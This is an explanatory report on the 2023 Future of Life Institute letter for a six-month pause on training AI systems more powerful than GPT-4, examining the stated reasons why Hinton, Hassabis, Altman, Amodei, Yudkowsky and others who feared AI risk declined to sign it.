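# Why some researchers who feared AI risk declined the 2023 letter for a six-month training pause

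## What the letter asked for and who declined to sign it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, released on 14 March 2023. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It was dated 22 March and published on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, but the labs went on training.

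Several prominent people who feared AI did not sign, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such models, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI lab DeepMind. At the end of May, both signed a different statement, which placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They clearly thought the danger was grave, but their views on a pause are harder to establish, because people can decline to sign a petition for reasons that have little to do with its aim.

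### Training runs and compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers feed it text, have it guess the next word, and adjust the numbers after each batch to make later guesses slightly better. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model more capable than any existing one, and it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

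Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in such a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, as Filan (2024) explains in episode *37* of the podcast AXRP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 2.6 billion billion operations per second over 95 days. Epoch AI rates this estimate as low-precision because it was inferred from the hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI did not disclose the actual number, citing competition and safety.

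Compute can stand in for a model's power because models improve with it in a fairly regular way. OpenAI, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), gave a striking demonstration. Its engineers trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants found by the fit. Because b is negative, every tenfold rise in C shrinks the first term by the same fraction, but more compute cannot bring the loss below c. Shortly after the big run began, the team extended the curve to GPT-4's size, and the final loss was very close to the curve. A similar extrapolation worked for most of a set of Python programming problems. It did not work for one reasoning task, on which earlier models had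 got worse as they grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Policy writers also like compute for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data center's operator may be able to confirm it. The advance estimate matters most for a pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", favors a compute limit partly because regulators could act on it before a dangerous ability appears.

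A fixed limit on training compute becomes outdated as better algorithms get more out of each operation, allowing stronger and stronger models to stay under it. The number of developers who can reach the limit also grows. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly half the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

GPT-4 was the leading AI model in March 2023. It passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. It correctly answered 86.4 percent of questions on a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5. It also invented facts and ranked below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested an early version, concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself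 and gather resources on its own. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, seven months before FLI's letter.

### The request, clause by clause

FLI built on a statement by OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now," so their stated disagreement was about timing.

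The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to stop only the training of the most powerful AI systems, while research in general could continue. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, added that systems already on the market could stay there and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors".

FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months", which is a minimum. It also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Read strictly, that condition has no deadline, and a lab that had not met it after six months should not resume training. People could therefore sign the letter in support of either a six-month break or an open-ended stop.

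The letter asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. In its FAQs, FLI reworded the phrase as "larger than GPT-4" and suggested compute as the measure, so that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". FLI did not name a threshold, and it could hardly have used the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had just declined to publish.

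The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". FLI did not name these actors, so readers had to guess whether they included Chinese developers, or American companies still some way behind OpenAI.

The letter said that if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". This was the only clause that called for compulsion, and it turned a voluntary request into a call for law. The letter did not specify which governments should act, what legal powers they should use, or how long the labs had to arrange a pause first.

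During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. That standard is very demanding for a technology whose makers, in FLI's words, could not "understand, predict, or reliably control" it. The letter also cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent, though they set a far lower bar, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research, and it expected this work to continue after the six months.

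FLI did not say who would check compliance or what access they would have to a company's machines. Nor did it define a breach, so it was unclear whether a lab could train a model with a better algorithm and just under GPT-4's compute, or keep refining GPT-4 itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models after training, lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier abilities below a compute limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model answers. A lab that tried any of them in April 2023 could have claimed to be keeping the pause. FLI also did not say whether the other labs could resume if one broke the pause, or whether the pause would end after six months, once the protocols were finished, or once there was the confidence it had asked for.

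Anyone deciding in late March whether to sign had only the letter to go on, because FLI didn't publish its policy recommendations until April.

### Signers, decliners and other non-signers

The best-known signers were Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three DeepMind researchers also appear on FLI's list of prominent names, though the company's chief executive does not. No one from OpenAI had signed early on, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*.

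Signing the letter was only a limited guide to a person's beliefs. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them among the earliest signers, and interviewed 21 of the 37 who replied. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic worry. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but Musk also said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Since people signed without expecting a pause, some who wanted one may also have chosen not to sign.

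Some non-signers doubted the danger itself. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award and then chief AI scientist at Meta, tweeted that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. He had reason to say he hadn't signed, because somebody had put his name on the list, along with Xi Jinping's, as PC Gamer noted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. VentureBeat reported that in a public discussion that April, LeCun compared the call to "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products but not research, and he thought human-level AI was too far off for anyone to design its safety features yet.

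Others thought FLI was pointing at the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that FLI cited in its first footnote. In a statement that Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations they agreed with, such as watermarking. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they attribute the harms of AI to what people and companies do with automated systems now, and ask regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices.

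People who think extinction from AI is a fantasy or a distraction have no reason to sign a letter that warns of losing control of civilization. It is harder to explain why some researchers who said publicly that advanced AI carries catastrophic risk also declined to sign.

The easiest way to tell who shared the fear is to check who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, immediately noticed that many of the signatories had not signed the March letter, and that Musk and Wozniak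 had signed the March letter but not the statement.

| | Signed the extinction statement | Did not sign it |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed the pause letter** | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto, Emad Mostaque | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
| **Did not sign it** | Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei, Kevin Scott, Bill Gates | Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

The lower left cell lists most of the relevant people who declined to sign. Altman ran OpenAI, Amodei was president of its rival Anthropic, and Scott was Microsoft's chief technology officer. FLI's second footnote cites earlier interviews with two of the people in the cell as evidence that the top labs acknowledged the danger. Hassabis urged caution in January 2023, and Altman admitted in March to being "a little bit scared".

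The test misses a good deal, though. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had kept the text short to unite people who disagreed about what to do. A signature therefore doesn't show what the signer thought about a pause. It also shows little about how strongly the signer feared extinction, since someone who puts the chance at one percent can sign as honestly as someone who puts it at fifty. Meyer also pointed out that the statement didn't commit the AI companies to any action that might limit their options. The statement came two months after the pause letter, and in that time Hinton left Google and views were changing quickly.

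The test can also miss people who feared AI. Musk was worried enough to ask for a pause, but he did not sign the statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear is clear without the test, since he is a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little.

### Tactical, design and substantive objections

A tactical objection is an objection to making this request at this time, and it leaves open whether a pause would be good. For example, a professor might welcome a pause but prefer to raise the idea with ministers in private, because she thinks a public letter will only make the companies more opposed to it.

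A design objection is about the pause's terms, such as its length, threshold or enforcement, so better terms could resolve it. For example, an engineer might refuse to sign FLI's letter for a six-month pause but sign one for a two-year pause with a stated compute limit and inspectors in the data centers.

A substantive objection to the pause would hold even if every developer stopped. For example, a safety researcher who is very afraid of advanced AI might believe that people can learn to control it only by experimenting on stronger models. That researcher would consider even a pause that everyone observed to be lost time.

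Many people objected that the pause letter wouldn't work, meaning that nobody could start, maintain or verify a pause. This feasibility objection may be tactical, if the speaker thinks no terms would persuade the labs this year, or about design, if inspectors would solve the problem. It is not substantive, because it would no longer apply if everyone had stopped and outsiders could confirm it. But people don't always give their deepest reason first. Someone who dislikes pausing altogether may find it easier to say publicly that rivals would cheat, because that sounds like regret. A feasibility objection alone is therefore poor evidence of what the speaker would do if the obstacle were removed.

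## What Geoffrey Hinton said

In several interviews in May 2023, just after announcing that he was leaving Google, Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. He said that people in other countries, above all China, would continue developing AI, and that AI is too useful for anyone to stop its development. In some of those interviews he also said that development *should* continue, not only that it would.

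### From March to early May 2023

CBS published an interview with Hinton on 25 March, four days before FLI published the letter, so the letter did not come up. According to the partial transcript *Geoffrey Hinton*, when asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, put the chance somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable". Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 or less. He said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them. He believed that sensible people would try to build AI that didn't kill everyone, but he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

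Hinton first spoke publicly about his resignation in the New York Times, on 1 May. He told its reporter Metz that he didn't think companies should "scale this up more" until they had understood whether they could control it. That is very close to FLI's condition that labs build more powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. Fortune (2023) noted the oddity that Hinton had not signed the letter although he wanted companies to think before scaling further.

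The same day, in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton said he expected AI to do far more good than harm in the near future, and for that reason, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". He said that if everybody in the US stopped, China "would just get a big lead". He also described himself as an expert on the science, not on policy.

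The two remarks are consistent if "scaling" means training larger models and "developing" covers everything else, such as finding uses for existing models. On that reading, Hinton wanted roughly what FLI wanted. But neither article quotes him drawing this distinction, and he may have leaned toward different views with the two reporters.

Hinton gave a third interview on 1 May, to Lazarus (2023) for the Spectator piece *The godfather of AI*. He said he saw no "chance whatsoever of getting a pause", because China would not pause if the West did. By then he thought there was a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he said that someone who understands very little about two possible outcomes should say 50 percent. He also said that Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, was worried too but didn't think OpenAI could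 solve the problem by stopping its research.

On 2 May Hinton told CNN that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* also quotes him as saying he had no solution to offer at present.

The next day he spoke at EmTech Digital, a technology conference in Massachusetts. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he granted it might be rational to stop developing AI but thought it naive to expect this to happen. This is the best evidence from that spring that he did not oppose stopping in principle. He also applied his point about rivals to companies, saying that in a capitalist system nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft. Competition between companies would therefore have made a pause difficult even if China had no AI industry.

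Hinton told Reuters on Friday 5 May that pausing was "utterly unrealistic". In the same interview, which Carrier Management republished, he said he was among those who think AI is an existential risk, and that the risk is close enough to need a lot of work and money right away. He said it was "very easy to recommend what you should do" about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but not at all clear what to do about AI.

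The comparison with burning carbon is a little awkward for Hinton. Coal and oil are also extremely useful, and countries that keep burning them also gain on countries that stop. If usefulness and rivalry were reason enough not to call for a halt, he should have been just as reluctant to recommend an end to burning carbon. Perhaps he had a reason beyond feasibility, such as thinking that AI's benefits were harder to replace or that stopping AI would not solve the problem as cutting emissions would.

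Hinton tweeted the same day that the possible benefits of AI were so great that "we should continue to develop it", while putting comparable resources into making it safe (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). As on the BBC, he was giving advice, not a forecast.

### The PBS interview of 9 May

Hinton gave his fullest answer in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), when the journalist Hari Sreenivasan asked why he hadn't signed. He called the request "completely unrealistic" because AI was so useful that people would develop it anyway, and said there was "no way that's going to be stopped". He expected AI to read medical scans quickly and accurately, and to help scientists design materials for more efficient solar cells, predict floods and earthquakes, forecast the weather and understand climate change.

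FLI, however, had asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Work on AI that reads scans or forecasts the weather could have continued during the six months. Hinton seems to have had a broader demand in mind. On CNN he had called the letter a petition "saying we should stop working on AI", and Sreenivasan had asked him about a pause on "the development of artificial intelligence". His argument is stronger if he was thinking of future general-purpose models that could do all of these jobs, because the profits would then come from the systems FLI wanted to hold back.

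Even so, people can delay useful things. Governments hold promising drugs off the market for years while companies test them, although patients badly want them. To argue that AI was unstoppable, Hinton also needed his other reason, that somebody else would go ahead. *“The godfather of AI” warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023) reports that he said later that month on NPR, the American public radio network, that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America, because the benefits and productivity gains were so large. Together, his two reasons amount to saying that AI is so valuable that no country will give it up just because another one does. Hinton offered no evidence about Chinese labs in these interviews, so they don't show whether China would really have raced ahead in 2023.

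On PBS, Hinton also said the letter was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention", though he didn't think a pause was a sensible thing to ask for. Like him, most of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed didn't expect a pause. They were willing to ask for one anyway to start a debate, while Hinton wanted to ask for something he thought could happen.

### Half the money for control

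He wanted to ask for more money for people who say that AI might be dangerous. He estimated on PBS that they received 1 percent of spending while 99 percent went into developing AI, and he thought the split should be "more like 50-50". The figures were rough, and he gave no source for them.

This would be a huge change, and its effect on the pace of AI would depend on where the money came from. For example, an industry that spends $99 million on development and $1 million on safety could reach an even split by moving $49 million to safety. Safety spending would rise fiftyfold and development spending would fall by almost half, which would probably slow AI down a good deal. If development spending stayed at $99 million instead, safety would need another $98 million, and total spending would nearly double.

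Hinton's objection to the pause also applies to the first version. A company that moved half of its development budget into safety would fall behind a rival that didn't, and he had just said that nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft. He did not explain why companies would accept this when they would not accept six months without a larger model. He also did not say who would pay or what would count as safety work. The definition matters because some work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, makes a product both safer and easier to sell.

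Still, the proposal has an advantage over a pause because it doesn't need everyone to take part. A lab that pauses alone may only lose ground, but if one lab or government pays for research on controlling AI, other labs can use the results, which does some good even when most companies ignore the advice. Someone who expects little cooperation has good reason to prefer this proposal.

Hinton told Sreenivasan that the developers of AI systems needed to research how to control them by doing "lots of little experiments" as they built them, before the systems got out of control. He said philosophers could not work this out by speculation, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly a test can show that they misunderstood it. He agreed with Sam Altman that people would inevitably develop AI and should put a lot of resources into control along the way.

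Hinton's point about experiments comes close to the substantive objection that people can learn to control AI only by working on ever stronger models, but he did not go that far. In May 2023, researchers knew little about how GPT-4 worked, and they could have run many experiments on it during a six-month pause. His point is therefore a much stronger argument against an indefinite halt than against the six-month minimum that FLI had asked for.

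### Why countries might cooperate after all

Hinton was hopeful about cooperation in the PBS interview. He said the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans would all dislike a superintelligence taking over, so "we will get collaboration between all the companies and all the countries". He compared this with the Cold War, when enemies worked together to prevent a nuclear war because one was in nobody's interest. Yet a week earlier he had told CNN that people in China would not stop if Americans did.

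He probably didn't change his mind in between, and presumably he saw no contradiction. In a single talk at EmTech, he said both that competition between the US and China made the development of AI inevitable and that everyone was "in the same boat" and ought to be able to cooperate against a takeover. He may have done the same on CNN. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* includes a clip that opens with the "blow the whistle" line from the CNN interview and continues with the "same boat" remark and the comparison to nuclear war.

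Hinton could consistently expect the United States and China to cooperate on controlling AI and still rule out an agreement to stop training larger models. The two countries might agree to share methods for keeping a model under human control, since each is safer if the other's models stay under control, and neither has to give up a product. If they agreed to stop training larger models, both would have to give up the advances in medicine and productivity that Hinton kept listing, and a country that secretly carried on would gain a lead. This is consistent with what he told Metz, that the best hope was for the world's leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling the technology.

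The two agreements may not stay separate. A government has to decide to start a nuclear war, and the war would bring no benefits such as better medical scans, but a company could lose control of an AI system by accident while trying to build a more useful product. Hinton himself believed that these systems become more dangerous as companies improve them. If the shared research failed to produce a reliable method of control, the only way left to prevent a takeover would be to stop building stronger models, and officials would again need the agreement that Hinton thought impossible.

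His hope also depends on governments believing in the danger. Metz reported that many other experts, including many of Hinton's own students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. A government that agrees with them has little reason to give anything up. If the danger became obvious to everyone, governments might cooperate on control, but by then they might also agree to a pause. On this reading, Hinton objected to the timing of the request in spring 2023, which would make his objection tactical. But he worded it less carefully, saying there was "no way" that anyone would stop AI without limiting the claim to any period.

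In October 2023, he seemed more open to the possibility that further AI development was not inevitable. He said in CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* that people might look back on this time as a turning point, when humanity had to decide "whether to develop these things further".

### Reasons that others have given for him

Some accounts of Hinton's refusal attribute reasons to him that he did not give. SlashGear's *Neural Network Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton Sounds The Alarm On AI* said he would have signed the letter but did not want to criticize companies like Google while working for them. This seems to misread the New York Times, where Metz wrote that Hinton had not signed and did not want to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. That may explain his silence in April, but it doesn't imply that he agreed with the letter. FLI was still collecting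 signatures after he resigned, but he spent that month explaining why the request made no sense to him.

Hinton believed that AI work could be hidden, which would make a pause impossible to verify, but he did not give this as a reason for declining to sign. While explaining to Metz why the AI race would be hard to end, he said that it might not stop without some kind of global regulation. He said such regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know whether a company or a country was working on AI in secret. When interviewers asked him about the letter, he talked about China and the benefits of AI, and did not mention inspection.

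In his answers about the letter, Hinton never said that six months was too short, too long or arbitrary. He thought there was no chance of getting a pause, so he had little reason to discuss its length.

Hinton added a reason of his own at an event in Toronto in February 2024. Asked whether AI was moving too fast, he said it was, but that he didn't think "we're going to solve it by slowing down", which he gave as his key reason for not signing the letter, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He said slowing down was not feasible because there was too much money in going fast, and pointed to OpenAI, where in his view people had tried to slow things down under rules written entirely in favor of safety, "and profits still won". But he also said that slowing down was "not the main point" and that the main point was to work out how to make AI benevolent.

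This second claim would hold even if every lab agreed to stop, so it is closer to a substantive objection than anything he had said about the letter in May 2023. But he made it almost a year after the letter, and people often give neater reasons in hindsight. It is also a fairly mild objection, because someone who thinks a pause doesn't address the main problem can still welcome the extra time to work on that problem.

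## What the other decliners said

Hinton had already left Google when he explained why he hadn't signed, but Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who also declined, were still running DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these three, only Altman clearly explained his decision in 2023. Outside the companies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and some academics and forum writers had their own objections.

### Demis Hassabis

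*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis and history of DeepMind published three years after the letter, quotes his explanation at length. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The quotations show how Hassabis remembered his decision after years of public argument about pauses, and he may have refined his reasons in that time.

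He told Mallaby that he didn't sign "because a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He asked who would have stopped and who would have monitored the pause. He said it would have been no use if only the signers had stopped, because "you need the whole world to pause, including China".

FLI had wanted all key actors to pause, including those who hadn't signed, but it didn't name an inspector or a government to enforce the pause, so Hassabis was asking about real gaps in the proposal. He also claimed less about China than Hinton did. Hinton predicted that people in China would carry on, while Hassabis said that a pause without China would be useless, leaving open whether China might join one.

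He also said a pause could have made things worse. He made the hardware overhang argument, imagining a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centers kept improving, so that a prodigy in a garage would end up with the power of a data center. He thought the race would then be even more "insane" than it already was. For now he saw some hope because there were only a few leading actors and they all knew each other, but after a moratorium "you'd be beholden to random actors".

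His imagined moratorium is twenty times as long as FLI's minimum, and home computers would not become as powerful as data centers in six months. He was making two arguments, that a short pause achieves nothing and that a long one is dangerous. Together they count against almost any pause that covers only AI training.

The small number of leading labs could also favor a pause, since a few people who know each other should find it easier to agree to one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who surveyed reactions to the letter on the forum LessWrong, thought that at most four organizations could train a model stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months. If he was right, spring 2023 was a fairly good time to try. Hassabis might reply that knowing the heads of a few Western labs wouldn't have helped with China.

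Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about signing the extinction statement too. He would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view, which he associated with Yann LeCun, that there was no risk at all. The statement let him do that without calling for a pause, which he thought useless.

He also told Mallaby that he suspected the risk was significant but expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". He evidently cared about the pace of AI but doubted that FLI's pause would gain any useful time.

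### Sam Altman

Altman had said before the letter that he took the danger seriously. He wrote in a February 2023 blog post that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential" (quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, 2023).

Sam Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video at an MIT event. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). But Business Today's *Sam Altman reacts to Elon Musk and other tech experts' letter* (2023) also quotes him as saying, "There are parts of the thrust that I really agree with".

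Altman's phrase "where we need the pause" suggests that he thought a pause was needed somewhere, perhaps on products built on existing models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports that he said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that had "all sorts of safety issues" and that the letter left them out. In late March, for example, the company released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the internet. FLI's pause on training would not have affected it.

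The gap is real, and Zvi saw it too. He wrote that if GPT-4 was dangerous, the danger would come from combining it with plug-ins. But he still thought training was the right thing to limit, because it takes a lot of money, expertise and specialized equipment, while a small group can build on an existing model. Altman was also in an odd position to complain about the gap, because OpenAI was releasing the products in question and could have held them back without anyone else's agreement.

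Gizmodo called Altman's reply "something of a non-answer". He gave a fuller one on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a hearing whether he would pause development for six months or longer. "I think the frame of the letter is wrong," Altman said, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said the important things were audits, red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He added that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for that release rather than have "a calendar-clock pause".

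Altman also said he wasn't sure what the labs would do after the six months, and wondered whether they would extend the pause or only then start writing rules. FLI had partly answered this, since it wanted labs and independent experts to write the rules during the pause, but it didn't clearly say what the labs should do if the experts failed to finish in time. Hawley asked the next witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards. She replied that she wasn't sure how practical a pause was.

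His own proposal also has a problem, because nobody can red-team a model that doesn't exist yet. A test "before training" would have to examine something else, such as the previous model or the lab's precautions, and the lab would have to wait for a pass before it could start training. If the test were hard and outsiders ran it, the wait could easily last longer than six months.

At the same hearing Altman supported licences for the most powerful models, and he called Senator Peter Welch's comparison to licences for nuclear reactors "a great analogy". He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he would prefer to go by what a model can do. Off the cuff, he suggested licensing models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He didn't want the rules to slow startups or open-source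 developers, or to slow American industry so much that China or somebody else progressed faster.

A licensing law would be stricter than the letter in one way, because it would be binding and have no end date. But Congress had not passed one, and OpenAI was free to train its next model while senators considered it. The letter asked the company to pause immediately.

Altman did expect that a pause would be necessary at times, when "we find something that we don't understand". Taken literally, that condition was already met, since FLI had written that nobody, not even their creators, could understand these systems. When Hawley pressed him, he said OpenAI saw nothing so worrying that merely training the next model would be dangerous, "but that may happen". He therefore objected mostly to how the pause was designed. He accepted that training might have to stop, but wanted it to stop once someone,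 presumably OpenAI, judged that a danger had been found.

Gary Marcus, a professor who had signed the letter, sat next to Altman on the panel. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He was mainly worried about release. He wanted a moratorium on releasing systems to something like 100 million people without outside review, but he wasn't sure that the training of GPT-5 needed to pause. Altman, who had declined to sign, proposed safety standards before training.

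Two weeks later Altman signed the extinction statement. Meyer said the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter but did get rid of "that contentious pause business altogether".

### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei is also on the Center for AI Safety's list of people who signed the extinction statement. Mallaby names him among those who refused to sign the pause letter, but he seems to have given no public reason in 2023.

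On 25 July he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the letter's best-known signers. His opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), mentions neither the letter nor a pause. But he did warn of a substantial risk that within two or three years AI could fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons, which would let many more people carry out large attacks.

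Amodei called for the United States to secure the supply of AI chips and the equipment that makes them, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and pay for research on testing, which he said was in its infancy. He argued that the supply-chain measures would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead to adversaries.

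This suggests that he shared Hinton's worry about what rivals would do while American labs held back, and that he hoped to deal with it by keeping chips from those rivals. But he was talking about regulation and did not apply the argument to FLI's request. In June 2026, according to Good Morning America, he said a pause would work only if all countries and AI labs agreed to it. He may have thought so in 2023 too, but a remark made three years later is weak evidence of why he didn't sign.

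### Eliezer Yudkowsky

In his TIME essay, as Zvi summarizes it, Yudkowsky called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad people were signing it. He would not sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems. Mallaby reports that Yudkowsky wanted governments to enforce the ban by shutting down servers, and said countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if others refused to join. In Mallaby's account, he thought it was worth even risking nuclear war to prevent a superintelligence that escapes human control.

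Mallaby calls this refusal a roundabout endorsement of Hassabis's argument, but Yudkowsky accepted only the part that said six months wouldn't help. Hassabis thought a long moratorium would be worse than a short one, while Yudkowsky thought only a long one could save anybody. Yudkowsky also had an answer to the question of who would make everyone comply. He wanted governments to do it, by force if necessary. He also wanted to close data centers, whereas Hassabis imagined a moratorium in which computing carried on as normal.

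Being glad that others sign a letter is an odd reason not to sign it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also thought the letter didn't go far enough and preferred the TIME essay, but he signed the letter because it was a step in the right direction. The two seem to have disagreed less about AI than about what a signature means. Yudkowsky may have feared that his would suggest that six months was enough.

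### Academics and forum writers

Like his colleagues who signed, Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thought AI was dangerous. He told Murray (2023) that people were adopting AI models faster than researchers could understand them, and that this could have "catastrophic consequences". But he thought the letter didn't focus enough on "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". In his view, the real danger is that models seem intelligent enough to use in critical applications but are less reliable than they seem. He also worried that a few companies controlled the technology.

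He is a borderline case among the decliners because the catastrophe he spoke of was people relying on faulty machines rather than machines escaping human control. His complaint about plans is only partly fair, because FLI did list measures, though it said little about how to carry them out.

Singh's colleague Pierre Baldi signed on the first day. He doubted that anyone could implement a real pause worldwide, but he thought the letter was useful for raising awareness. Hinton had much the same doubt and refused to sign, so doubt about feasibility can't fully explain why someone declined.

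Some people refused to sign even though they would have welcomed the pause. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, thought a six-month pause would be "pretty good if attained" and would have signed a letter that argued only for that. The commenter objected mainly to the Future of Life Institute letter's promise of protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because no such protocols existed.

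The commenter worried that if the letter succeeded, the companies might pause, agree on some protocols and announce that their systems were now safe. A signer who then said that no protocol could show this would look dishonest, because the companies could point out that the signer had endorsed a letter saying experts could find one in six months. Somebody replied that six months was only a minimum. The commenter admitted having misread this but had other complaints.

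One objection was to the threat of a government moratorium. The commenter expected governments to use vague new powers badly, pointed to their handling of Covid, and preferred to keep arguing with the people who ran the labs. After thinking about it overnight, the commenter still wouldn't sign. These are objections to the letter's design, and a shorter letter could have met most of them. But it might have lost other supporters, since some people may have signed because of the proposed regulation.

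Another commenter in the same discussion feared that the pause would stop only OpenAI, which was ahead, while the other labs kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Several labs would then be level, and none could slow down later for safety without risking falling behind. This could happen even if every lab obeyed, because the letter allowed training up to GPT-4's level. Zvi doubted that six months would seriously cut into OpenAI's lead, and wrote that if it did, "the lead wasn't worth much".

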